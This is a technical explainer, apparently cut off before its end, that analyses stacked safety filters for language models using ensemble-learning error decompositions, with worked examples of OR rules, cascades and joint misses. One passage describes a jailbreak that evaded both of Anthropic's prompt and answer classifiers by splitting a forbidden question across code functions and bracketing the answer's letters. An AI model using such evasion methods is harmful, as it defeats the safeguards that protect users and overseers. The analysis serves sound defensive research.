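# Ambiguity and bias–variance–covariance decompositions for stacked safety filters

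## Stacked safety filters and the errors they can share

A safety filter, or content filter, is a program that checks a language model's inputs or outputs and either passes or blocks them. Companies that run large models usually put several filters around the same model, hoping that one will catch what another misses. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such an arrangement for GPT-6 Astra: the model's trained refusals, classifiers that monitor its traffic, and offline abuse detection.

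Ensemble learning, the part of machine learning that studies groups of predictors, has two classic results on why a group can do better than its members: Krogh and Vedelsby's ambiguity decomposition and Ueda and Nakano's bias–variance–covariance decomposition. Both concern groups whose outputs are averaged, which dilutes any one member's error. In most stacks of safety filters, however, any single filter can block an input, so harm gets through only if all of them fail on the same input.

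### What a filter does and how it errs

Most filters give an input x a score s(x) that rises with how harmful x appears. They flag x if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ and pass it otherwise. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the decision this way for the misuse filters they developed at Google DeepMind. The input x may be a user's prompt or a whole exchange of prompt and answer. For an agent, a model that acts through software tools, it may be a proposed action such as a command to delete a database.

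A filter can make two errors. A miss is a harmful input that the filter lets through, and a false alarm is a benign input that it blocks. The miss rate is a share of the harmful inputs, and the false alarm rate is a share of the benign ones. Raising the threshold for blocking produces more misses and fewer false alarms. Some filters also have a third verdict, "review", which sends the input to a person. Whether a harmful input with that verdict counts as a miss depends on whether anyone is there to review it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of filters for agents' actions, therefore reports every result under both assumptions.

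Developers often fix the false alarm rate first and accept the miss rate that comes with it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built filters for Anthropic's Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, they set many of their thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Nearly all real traffic is benign, so even a low false alarm rate inconveniences many people. An earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its use in deployment. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in traffic unrelated to security. Their filter screens for cyberattacks, and an attacker's request can closely resemble a defender's.

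Four kinds of filter are common around language models:

- Pattern rules search the text for fixed expressions; the rule layer that Yang tested has 174 of them.
- Trained classifiers are separate models, often small language models, that developers fine-tune on labelled examples until they output a harm score.
- Probes are very small models, sometimes a single linear function, that compute a score from the protected model's internal activations, the numbers it produces anyway while it processes text.
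- Language-model judges are general chat models that receive the input together with written instructions and return a verdict.

Safety filters differ greatly in how much computation they need. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. This gap largely explains why developers run filters in sequence instead of running all of them on everything.

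### Three ways to combine filters

An averaging system takes the mean of the filters' scores, sometimes with unequal weights, and blocks the input if the mean exceeds a threshold. It misses a harmful input when the mean is at or below that threshold, regardless of what each filter would have decided alone. Suppose two filters give scores between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.6. If a harmful input scores 0.9 and 0.2, the mean is 0.55 and the input gets through, even though one filter scored it 0.9. Had the second score been 0.4, the mean would have been 0.65 and the system would have blocked the input.

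Under the OR rule each filter keeps its own threshold, and the stack blocks an input if at least one filter flags it. A harmful input gets through only when every filter misses it. Write m₁(x) for the miss indicator of filter 1, which is 1 if the filter lets the harmful input x through and 0 if it catches it. The miss indicator of a stack of k filters is then the product

m₁(x) · m₂(x) · … · mₖ(x),

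because a single 0 makes the whole product 0. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful inputs for which the product equals 1. False alarms add up in the opposite way, since any one filter can raise one on behalf of the stack. With thresholds held fixed, another filter can therefore never increase the stack's misses and can never reduce its false alarms.

The name "OR" can be confusing because other fields use it differently. In *Combining Multiple Biometrics*, which discusses systems that check a person's identity with two tests, the "OR" rule accepts anyone who passes at least one test. A filter stack that blocks on any flag admits only what passes every filter, so it corresponds to the "AND" rule in that setting.

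A joint miss occurred in Anthropic's earlier system, which had one classifier for prompts and another for the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attack that scattered a forbidden question across several functions in code, where the prompt classifier did not recognise it. The attacker then told the model to reassemble the question and answer with brackets between the letters, which hid the answer from the other classifier. Because the attack included a way past each classifier, their separate miss rates on ordinary attacks would have been a poor guide to its success.

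A rejection cascade applies the OR rule in sequence, with each filter blocking what it flags and passing the rest to the next. The order affects how much computation the stack needs, because later filters receive less traffic, but it doesn't affect the stack's verdicts as long as no filter alters the input. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) treats a stack of seven safeguards as an ensemble, and some of the seven do alter the input: one sends the model several copies of the prompt with some characters changed, and another adds a system prompt that encourages refusal. When a layer changes the prompt, the next layer receives a different input, so each layer's misses on the original prompt no longer determine what the whole stack lets through.

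An escalation cascade reverses the logic. A first filter sends only what it flags to a second, and the system blocks the input only if the second flags it too. The design has a long history in image recognition. Viola and Jones, in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, proposed it in 2001 for problems such as finding faces, where almost every patch of an image contains no face and cheap early stages can discard most patches. Saberian and Vasconcelos (2014) put the rule in general terms: a cascade declares an example a target if and only if all its stages do. When the target is a harmful input, one stage's miss is enough to let it through. For two filters the miss indicator of the cascade is

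1 − (1 − m₁(x)) · (1 − m₂(x)),

which is 1 if either filter misses and 0 only if both catch. Viola and Jones accordingly trained each stage for a very high detection rate and tolerated a modest false positive rate, since later stages can still clear a false positive but can never recover a face that an earlier one has thrown away.

Cunningham and colleagues followed the same reasoning when they built a two-stage system for Claude. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test sets, which meant sending about 10% of all traffic to the second stage. A first-stage flag uses more computing time but does not by itself cause a refusal.

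Deployed systems often mix these rules. In the final version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. For those exchanges, the system computes a weighted average, 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and refuses if the average is too high. In a month-long trial on production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so roughly one escalation in a hundred would have ended in a refusal. A harmful exchange can get past this system if the probe doesn't escalate it or if the average is too low.

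Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds. The system passes inputs that score at or below the lower one, blocks those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language-model judge. The probe can block an input on its own, as under the OR rule, but the judge never sees inputs that the probe passes. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another mixture. Several fast classifiers check whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a flag from any of them sends it to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether to block. The first tier uses the OR rule, and an escalation cascade connects it to the second. A harmful conversation passes if all the fast classifiers miss it or if the reasoning model does.

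### The multiplication argument

The usual case for stacking filters under the OR rule is a multiplication. If one filter misses a tenth of harmful inputs and a second filter also misses a tenth, the two together should miss a tenth of a tenth, or 1%. Yang gives the argument with measured miss rates from a set of 560 agent actions that a filter ought to block. The pattern rules missed 13.4% of them and one language-model judge missed 10.5%, which multiplies to about 1.4%. (The observed joint miss rates agreed with such predictions for some pairs of filters and far exceeded them for others.)

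Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. They discuss AI safety techniques in general, but the same arithmetic applies to filters. Suppose safety depends on one technique that fails with probability 0.01. Now suppose ten techniques replace it, each failing with probability 0.1, and harm requires all ten to fail at once. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.0000000001, which is a hundred million times lower than with the single technique. If the ten techniques always fail together, each still with probability 0.1, the probability of harm is 0.1, which is ten times higher than with the single technique.

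The argument needs the assumption of independence, and it helps to see where the assumption enters. For two filters, the joint miss rate is always exactly

(miss rate of filter A) × (miss rate of filter B on the inputs that A misses).

The multiplication argument replaces the second factor with B's miss rate on all harmful inputs. This is accurate if the inputs that A misses are, on average, as hard for B as harmful inputs in general. If they are harder, the true joint miss rate is higher than the product. Alotaibi and Ahmed express the condition for the product to be correct as zero correlation between the two filters' miss indicators.

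The independence assumption becomes more demanding as layers are added. In the ten-layer illustration, the last technique must still succeed nine times in ten when the other nine have all failed. Pairwise independence does not guarantee this. An input that has passed nine filters is unusual, and there is no general reason to expect a tenth to treat it like any other input. One failure in ten billion is also far too rare for an ordinary test to observe, so that figure rests almost entirely on the assumption.

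OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training removes one source of shared errors, but others remain. For example, a request in an obscure code may defeat both safeguards however their developers trained them. Alotaibi and Ahmed complain that researchers in language-model security tend to assume two mechanisms have independent errors because they look different, without measuring whether they fail on different inputs.

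### A running example

In a hypothetical example, two filters, A and B, screen 1,000 harmful prompts under the OR rule. Each filter alone misses 100 of them, a miss rate of 10%. The table shows how the prompts divide if the misses are independent and if they overlap completely.

| Harmful prompts | Independent misses | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters miss | 10 | 100 |
| Only A misses | 90 | 0 |
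| Only B misses | 90 | 0 |
| Neither misses | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the filters' errors are independent, B catches 90 of the 100 prompts that A misses, and the joint miss rate is 1%. If their errors overlap completely, B catches none of the 100, and the joint miss rate stays at 10%, the same as without B. B would still raise false alarms on benign prompts without making the system any safer. Testing each filter separately would give a miss rate of 10% for both filters in either case.

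If A and B never missed the same prompt, there would be no joint misses, and the stack would do better than multiplying the miss rates predicts. In practice, the concern is that some prompts are difficult for both filters, so the range of interest is from 10 joint misses to 100. The two decompositions from ensemble learning relate a group's error to how much its members disagree and how their errors vary together, which the separate miss rates don't show. The question is whether either decomposition can be used to predict where between 10 and 100 a given stack will fall.

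## The two decompositions for averaged predictors

Krogh and Vedelsby, and later Ueda and Nakano, studied regression, in which a predictor outputs a number that should be as close as possible to a target. They measured error as the squared distance from the target. A safety filter fits this setting if it outputs a harm score between 0 and 1 and the target is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a benign one.

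### The ambiguity decomposition

Suppose an ensemble has M members, each a predictor that receives the same input. Member i outputs fᵢ, and the ensemble outputs the weighted average f̄ = Σ wᵢfᵢ, summed over the members. The weights wᵢ are positive and add up to 1; with equal weights, each is 1/M. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, define the ambiguity at that input as Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)², the weighted variance of the members' outputs around f̄. It is zero only if all members give the same output.

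Krogh and Vedelsby left out most of the algebra that connects ambiguity to error. Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004), in *Diversity Creation Methods*, give a short proof. It starts from the average squared error of the members for a target t, then adds and subtracts f̄ inside the square:

Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − t)²

= Σ wᵢ[(fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − t)]²

= Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − t) Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − t)² Σ wᵢ

= Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − t)².

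The last step relies on the weights adding up to 1. This makes Σ wᵢ equal to 1, and it makes Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) equal to f̄ − f̄, which is 0, so the middle term disappears. Moving the ambiguity to the other side gives the decomposition:

(f̄ − t)² = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − t)² − Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

The ensemble's error equals the average member error minus the ambiguity. This holds exactly for every input, so it also holds on average over many inputs.

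The table shows an invented example in which three equally weighted filters score one prompt 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. It gives the errors if the prompt is harmful (target 1) and if it is benign (target 0).

| | Score | Squared error if harmful | Squared error if benign | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Filter 2 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
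| Filter 3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average over the filters | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Ensemble | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | |

If the prompt is harmful, the average member error is 0.22 and the ambiguity is 0.06, so the ensemble's error is 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16. If it is benign, the average member error is 0.42 and the ambiguity is still 0.06, so the ensemble's error is 0.36.

Ambiguity is an average of squares with positive weights, so it can't be negative. The ensemble's error therefore never exceeds the average error of its members, and it is strictly lower whenever they disagree. A single member can still do better than the ensemble. If the prompt is harmful, filter 1 alone has an error of 0.01, far below the ensemble's 0.16. Brown and colleagues point out that someone who can't tell which member is best for a given input does better on average by combining them than by picking one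 at random.

The target t does not appear in the ambiguity, so the ambiguity is 0.06 in both cases and can be computed from the filters' outputs alone, without knowing whether the prompt is harmful. The average member error and the ensemble's error still require labels. Krogh and Vedelsby warn that low ambiguity does not imply low error. If all three filters had scored the prompt 0.1, the ambiguity would have been zero, but the error would have been 0.01 for a benign prompt and 0.81 for a harmful one.

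The average member error is at least as large as the ambiguity, because the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative. High ambiguity therefore means that the average member error is also high. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples for five small neural networks learning a square wave, a function that jumps between two values. At each step they drew 800 random inputs and added the one with the highest ambiguity to the training set, with its correct value. The ensemble reached a significantly lower error than it did with randomly chosen examples.

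### Bias, variance and covariance

The ambiguity decomposition applies to one particular set of trained predictors, so it doesn't show how well the same method would do after retraining. *Generalization error of ensemble estimators* (Ueda and Nakano, 1996) addresses this with a formula for the expected error in terms of bias, variance, covariance and noise.

In their formula the input and its target are fixed, and the training draws are random: the choices of training data, labels and seed that produce each member. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network that learns the sine function from a few noisy points and then has to estimate sin(2), which is about 0.909. Every new training draw gives a slightly different estimate, so the possible outputs form a distribution around some mean. Let E[·] stand for an average over training draws. Three quantities then describe the members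 at this input:

- The bias of member i is E[fᵢ] − t, the distance from the target to its average output. It can be positive or negative.
- The variance of member i is E[(fᵢ − E[fᵢ])²], which measures how much its output changes from one training draw to another.
- The covariance of members i and j is E[(fᵢ − E[fᵢ])(fⱼ − E[fⱼ])]. It is positive if training draws that raise one member's output also tend to raise the other's.

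Below, "bias" and "var" stand for the averages of bias and variance over the M members, and "cov" for the average covariance over all pairs of different members. The weights are equal. The derivation again adds and subtracts a mean, this time E[f̄], the average output of the whole ensemble over training draws:

E[(f̄ − t)²] = (E[f̄] − t)² + E[(f̄ − E[f̄])²]

The cross term disappears because f̄ − E[f̄] averages to zero. In the remaining expression, E[f̄] − t is simply the average of the members' biases. The other part is the variance of an average of M outputs. Expanding its square produces M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, all divided by M²:

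E[(f̄ − E[f̄])²] = [M · var + M(M − 1) · cov] / M² = (1/M) var + (1 − 1/M) cov

Together these give the bias–variance–covariance decomposition:

E[(f̄ − t)²] = bias² + (1/M) var + (1 − 1/M) cov

If the target is noisy, for example because human raters disagree about a borderline prompt, its expected value replaces t and the formula gains a constant term, the variance of the noise, which no ensemble can reduce. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, note that an equivalent decomposition appeared in finance, in Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on portfolios. An investor who spreads money over many shares also averages returns that may rise and fall together.

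The bias term is the square of the average bias, so biases in opposite directions cancel. If one member is on average 0.2 too high and another 0.2 too low, the average of their predictions has no bias.

The next table shows the effect of ensemble size for different values of the average covariance. The figures are again invented, with an average bias of 0.1 and an average variance of 0.04.

| Members (M) | Covariance 0 | Covariance 0.01 | Covariance 0.04 |
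|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| 4 | 0.0200 | 0.0275 | 0.0500 |
| 10 | 0.0140 | 0.0230 | 0.0500 |
| 100 | 0.0104 | 0.0203 | 0.0500 |
| Limit for large M | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0500 |

As M grows, var/M goes to zero and the expected error approaches bias² + cov, plus any noise. Averaging removes the part of the variance that the members do not share, but none of their common bias. If the covariance is as large as the variance, averaging does not reduce the error. Negative covariance makes averaging more effective. For example, two members with a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of −0.04 cancel each other's fluctuations completely. The variance of the average can't be negative, so the average covariance can't fall below −var/(M − 1). This bound approaches zero as M grows, so the average covariance in a large ensemble can be only slightly negative.

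The covariance in this formula measures how two filters' scores vary together across training draws for a fixed input. Two filters with independent training draws have zero covariance on every input, even if both nearly always give the same harmful prompt a low score. Their shared failure counts as bias. Low covariance over training draws is therefore not evidence that two filters fail on different prompts.

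### Why one cannot simply maximise ambiguity

Both results give the error of the same average, so the expected value of the ambiguity decomposition must equal Ueda and Nakano's formula. Brown and colleagues worked out which parts correspond. With equal weights,

expected average member error = bias² + Ω,

expected ambiguity = Ω − [(1/M) var + (1 − 1/M) cov],

where Ω = var + (1/M) Σ (E[fᵢ] − E[f̄])². The quantity Ω combines the average variance with the spread of the members' expected outputs. It occurs in both lines and cancels when one subtracts the ambiguity from the average member error, which leaves exactly the bias–variance–covariance formula.

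If all members have the same expected output, as they do when one training process produces them all, the spread is zero and the expected ambiguity simplifies to (1 − 1/M)(var − cov). Lower covariance raises ambiguity without affecting the average member error, so the ensemble improves. Higher variance also raises ambiguity, but it raises the average member error by more, so the ensemble gets worse.

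The table below compares these cases for the four-member ensemble with an average covariance of 0.01.

| | Average member error | Expected ambiguity | Expected ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ensemble | 0.0500 | 0.0225 | 0.0275 |
| Covariance lowered to 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0300 | 0.0200 |
| Independent noise of variance 0.04 added to each member | 0.0900 | 0.0525 | 0.0375 |

Adding noise more than doubles the ambiguity, but it also raises the ensemble's error by more than a third. Someone who looked only at the disagreement between members would choose the worst of the three ensembles. Moving the members' expected outputs apart without changing their average increases ambiguity and average member error by the same amount, so the ensemble's error does not change.

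Krogh and Vedelsby had seen the trade-off in their own experiment. They trained five networks on 200 examples of the square wave and withheld a different subset from each, hoping that the extra disagreement would outweigh the loss of training data. Withholding 40 examples from each network gave about the same ensemble error as withholding none. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and they concluded that it was unclear when the method would help.

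A more direct approach is to include ambiguity in the training objective. Brown and colleagues consider networks that minimise

average member error − κ × ambiguity,

where κ lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 each network learns separately. At κ = 1 the objective is the ensemble's own error, so the networks learn as one large model, and values in between give a mixture. The decomposition also shows why κ should not exceed 1. The objective equals the ensemble's error minus (κ − 1) times the ambiguity, so with κ above 1 the networks could lower it without limit by moving ever further apart while their mean stayed on target.

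Brown and colleagues show that this objective is equivalent to the existing method of negative correlation learning. On a chemistry data set, twelve networks trained with an intermediate setting had a mean squared error of 0.587, compared with 0.769 for twelve networks trained separately. But on another data set, negative correlation learning did significantly worse than the standard methods of bagging and boosting. It helped most in large ensembles of simple networks and could do little for very complex networks. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (Reeve and Brown, 2018) describes diversity in this method as a form of inverse regularisation. Regularisation restricts how flexibly a model can fit its data, and rewarding diversity loosens that restriction.

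### Other losses and the centroid condition

Classifiers that output probabilities often train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) extend the decompositions to cross-entropy and many other losses. They write that people often wrongly cite Krogh and Vedelsby's result to explain why all ensembles work, although it holds only for squared error and an arithmetic mean.

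Their general result has the form

expected ensemble loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity,

where diversity is the expected ambiguity, measured with the chosen loss instead of squared distance. It is never negative and contains no label. The result requires a loss for which a single model's expected loss splits into noise, bias and variance, with a variance that does not depend on the label. It also requires a particular way of combining the members: the ensemble's output must be their centroid.

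The centroid of predictions q₁, …, q_M is the value z that minimises the average loss (1/M) Σ ℓ(z, qᵢ), where z takes the place of the target in the loss ℓ. For squared error, the derivative of this average is twice the difference between z and the arithmetic mean. It is zero when z equals that mean, so ordinary averaging is the right way to combine the predictions.

For cross-entropy the calculation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It equals the cross-entropy when the target is a definite label. With two classes, the average divergence is lowest when

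ln[z/(1 − z)] = (1/M) Σ ln[qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ)].

The log-odds of a probability q are ln[q/(1 − q)]. The centroid is the probability whose log-odds equal the average of the members' log-odds. Taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class, then rescaling the two means so that they add up to 1, gives the same result.

Wood and colleagues illustrate the conversion with the probabilities 0.7 and 0.97. Their log-odds are about 0.85 and 3.48, and the average, 2.16, corresponds to a probability of about 0.90. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 0.835. If the two numbers are two filters' estimates of the probability that a prompt is harmful, we can calculate how far each combination's cross-entropy falls below the filters' average cross-entropy.

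| Combining rule | Combined probability | Reduction if harmful | Reduction if benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid (mean log-odds) | 0.897 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.835 | 0.013 | 0.553 |

With the centroid, the reduction is the same for either label, as in the squared-error example. With the arithmetic mean, it is about 40 times larger for a benign prompt than for a harmful one. Wood and colleagues prove that averaging probabilities never gives a higher cross-entropy than the members' average, but the reduction depends on the label as well as on the members' disagreement. In this example the centroid does better on a harmful prompt and worse on a benign one, and Wood and colleagues do not claim that it is the better predictor.

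The proof of the general result uses a bias–variance decomposition twice. This decomposition describes how a random prediction varies around its centroid. The first step treats the M members as M equally likely outcomes, which gives an ambiguity decomposition: the ensemble's loss equals the average member loss minus the average loss between the centroid and the members. The second step applies the bias–variance decomposition to each member over its training draws, which splits the average member loss into noise, average bias and average variance.

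For squared error, this gives an alternative to Ueda and Nakano's formula, with a different bias term. Wood and colleagues average the members' squared biases, while Ueda and Nakano square the average bias. In the earlier example of two members with biases of 0.2 and −0.2, the two terms are 0.04 and 0. The difference is the spread of the members' expected outputs, which also appears in Ω. This spread is zero if all the members come from one training process, so averaging copies of one filter trained with different seeds cannot reduce bias, though averaging different kinds of filter may.

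Wood and colleagues also measured the terms on real data. When they added more decision trees to an ensemble that predicted house prices in California, average bias and average variance stayed constant, and diversity accounted for the whole improvement. On images of handwritten digits, the squared correlation between diversity and the reduction in classification errors was about 0.996 when they varied the number of trees. It fell to about 0.59 when they used ten trees and varied their depth, because depth also changes the bias and variance of the individual trees. Small neural networks were more diverse than large ones, but the ensemble of large networks was more accurate. Diversity is therefore a good guide to ensemble performance only among ensembles whose members are about equally good.

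It is less clear exactly which losses permit such a decomposition. The result covers all Bregman divergences, which include squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. J. V. Hansen's thesis *Combining Predictors* (2000) derives a family of error functions with a variance that does not depend on the target and claims that no others have this property. Wood and colleagues still described the necessary and sufficient conditions as an open question in 2023. They did settle the case of zero-one loss, which counts each verdict as right or wrong, by showing that the difference between the average member's loss and the ensemble's loss depends on the label, whatever the combining rule.

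## Disagreement between filters when any one of them can block

Krogh and Vedelsby's identity holds for any numbers, so it also holds for verdicts if a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Suppose one of two filters flags a harmful prompt. The mean verdict is 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25, which equals the average member error of 0.5 minus the ambiguity of 0.25. But the system must either flag the prompt or pass it, and the identity does not cover how turning the mean into a single verdict changes the error. Under the OR rule, the stack flags the prompt and the error falls from 0.25 to 0. If the prompt were benign, the same flag would raise the error from 0.25 to 1.

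A verdict's error is its zero-one loss. The average error is the miss rate on harmful inputs and the false alarm rate on benign ones.

### Why the label matters

Wood and colleagues prove with one example that the gain from combining verdicts depends on the label. Suppose three of five filters flag a prompt and two pass it. The table shows the filters' average error and the whole system's error for each verdict the system might give.

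| System's verdict | True label | Average member error | System's error | Gain from combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Harmful | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Flag | Benign | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Pass | Harmful | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Pass | Benign | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The five verdicts are the same in every row. Whichever verdict the combining rule returns, the gain is positive for one label and negative for the other, so it can't be calculated from the verdicts alone. Wood and colleagues call the gain, averaged over inputs and training draws, the diversity-effect. It equals the expected ambiguity for squared error but can be negative for zero-one loss, in which case the ensemble does worse than its average member.

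The diversity-effect is still useful for breaking down an ensemble's error when labels are available. On images of handwritten digits, Wood and colleagues compared bagging, which trains decision trees on random samples of the data, with random forests, which also randomise how each tree splits the data. The random forest did worse than bagging when both had few trees, but overtook it as trees were added. Its individual trees varied more between training sets, but in larger ensembles a higher diversity-effect made up for this.

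A single filter that developers retrain many times shows the same dependence on the label. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, starts from the "main prediction", which for zero-one loss is the most common verdict over all training draws. The bias is 1 if the main prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance is the share of training draws that give a different verdict from the main prediction. With two possible verdicts and no noise in the labels,

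expected error = bias + variance, if the main prediction is right,

expected error = bias − variance, if the main prediction is wrong.

Suppose 30% of training draws produce a filter that misses a certain harmful prompt. The main prediction is a flag, the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.3, so the expected error is 0.3. If 70% of draws produce a filter that misses it, the main prediction is a pass, the bias is 1 and the variance is again 0.3, so the expected error is 0.7. In the second case, more variance would mean fewer errors, because any filter that departs from the main prediction is right. Domingos suggests that this is partly why unstable methods such as decision trees often classify well.

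In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, Domingos lists the drawbacks of earlier attempts to write zero-one loss as a plain sum of bias and variance. Kong and Dietterich's variance can be negative, Breiman's decomposition is undefined for a single input, and Kohavi and Wolpert's assigns some bias even to the best possible classifier. Domingos instead keeps one definition of bias and variance for all losses and lets the sign in front of the variance change.

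Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized Ambiguity Decompositions for Classification*, trace the problem to the curvature of the loss. For a smooth loss ℓ and an ensemble that outputs the weighted average f̄, they obtain

ambiguity = ½ Σ wᵢ ℓ″(fᵢ*, y) (fᵢ − f̄)²,

where y is the label, ℓ″ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, and fᵢ* is some number between fᵢ and f̄. Squared error has a constant second derivative of 2, which gives back the original ambiguity. Logistic loss, which is cross-entropy written in terms of log-odds, has a second derivative that is the same for both labels. Its ambiguity is therefore label-free, and Jiang and colleagues could estimate it from unlabelled data.

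Zero-one loss is a step, so it has no second derivative at the point where the verdict changes. Jiang and colleagues approximate the step with smooth functions and take the limit. If a flag and a harmful label both count as +1, and a pass and a benign label as −1, the result is

ambiguity = ½ [sign(y f̄) − y f̄].

If two of three equally weighted filters are right, y f̄ is 1/3 and the ambiguity is 1/3. If only one is right, y f̄ is −1/3 and the ambiguity is −1/3. The ambiguity can be negative because its formula still depends on the label y.

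### Good and bad diversity

Brown and Kuncheva gave names to the positive and negative cases in 2010. In their decomposition for majority votes, which Wood and colleagues restate, let D be the share of members that the vote overrules on a given input. Then

error of the vote = average member error − D, if the vote is right,

error of the vote = average member error + D, if the vote is wrong.

Disagreement is called "good diversity" when the vote is right and "bad diversity" when it is wrong. The formula holds in both cases. If the vote is right, the members that disagree with it are exactly those in error, so D equals the average member error and their difference is 0. If the vote is wrong, the members that disagree with it are exactly those that are right, so the average member error and D add up to 1.

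The next table has invented figures for three filters and ten harmful prompts. Each filter misses four of the ten in both columns.

| | Misses in pairs | Misses mostly alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that exactly one filter misses | 0 | 9 |
| Prompts that exactly two filters miss | 6 | 0 |
| Prompts that all three filters miss | 0 | 1 |
| Average miss rate | 40% | 40% |
| Miss rate of a majority vote | 60% | 10% |
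| Miss rate under the OR rule | 0% | 10% |

When the misses come in pairs, the majority vote does worse than any single filter, because two wrong filters outvote the third on six prompts. Under the OR rule, the stack misses nothing, because the third filter's flag is enough to block. The worst arrangement for a majority vote is therefore the best for an OR stack, so advice on diversity from the voting literature needs checking before it is applied to stacked filters.

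### Two filters under the OR rule

Brown and Kuncheva's formula also holds for the OR rule, because the check of the formula did not depend on how the system reached its verdict. An OR stack overrules a filter only by flagging an input that the filter passed. That flag is right if the input is harmful and wrong if it is benign, so all disagreement is good diversity on harmful inputs and bad diversity on benign ones.

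For two filters this leads to an exact formula in terms of ambiguity. The miss indicators m₁ and m₂ are 0 or 1, so each equals its own square, which gives

(m₁ − m₂)² = m₁ + m₂ − 2m₁m₂.

Solving for the stack's miss indicator gives

m₁m₂ = (m₁ + m₂)/2 − (m₁ − m₂)²/2.

The mean of two verdicts lies halfway between them, so each is |m₁ − m₂|/2 away from it, and the ambiguity is (m₁ − m₂)²/4. Averaging over harmful inputs,

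stack's miss rate = average miss rate − 2 × ambiguity.

For a benign input, let a₁ and a₂ be 1 if the filter raises a false alarm and 0 if it does not. The stack's indicator is a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂, which the same algebra turns into (a₁ + a₂)/2 + (a₁ − a₂)²/2. Averaging over benign inputs,

stack's false alarm rate = average false alarm rate + 2 × ambiguity.

In the running example, if filters A and B miss harmful prompts independently, they disagree on 180 of the 1,000 harmful prompts. Each disagreement has an ambiguity of 1/4, so the average ambiguity over all 1,000 prompts is 0.045. The stack's miss rate is the filters' average miss rate minus twice the average ambiguity, or 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. If the filters miss exactly the same prompts, the ambiguity is 0 and the stack's miss rate stays at 0.10.

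Now suppose, again with invented figures, that each filter flags 50 of 10,000 benign prompts and that both flag 10 of the same prompts. They disagree on 80 prompts, so the ambiguity is 0.002. The stack's false alarm rate is the filters' average rate plus twice the ambiguity, which is 0.005 + 0.004 = 0.009, or 90 prompts.

The ambiguity in each formula can be computed without labels only after the inputs have been sorted into harmful and benign, which itself requires labelling them. Suppose that the two filters screen a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the rates above, they disagree on 180 harmful prompts and about 7,990 benign ones, so only about 2% of their disagreements are on harmful prompts. An engineer who counts disagreements in unlabelled traffic is therefore measuring almost only bad diversity. If each filter still misses 100 harmful prompts after retraining, the two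 can disagree on at most 200 harmful prompts, 20 more than now. So if retraining raises the total number of disagreements by 1,000, benign prompts account for at least 980 of the increase.

### Three or more filters

The formulas for two filters do not extend to three. Each stack in the table below has three filters and screens 1,000 invented harmful inputs.

| | Stack P | Stack Q | Stack R |
|---|---|---|---|
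| Inputs that no filter misses | 820 | 800 | 795 |
| Inputs that one filter misses | 100 | 160 | 170 |
| Inputs that two filters miss | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| Inputs that all three miss (joint misses) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Average miss rate | 8.67% | 8.67% | 8.67% |
| Ambiguity | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0411 |
| Joint misses of two filters, average over the pairs | 26.7 | 26.7 | 25.0 |

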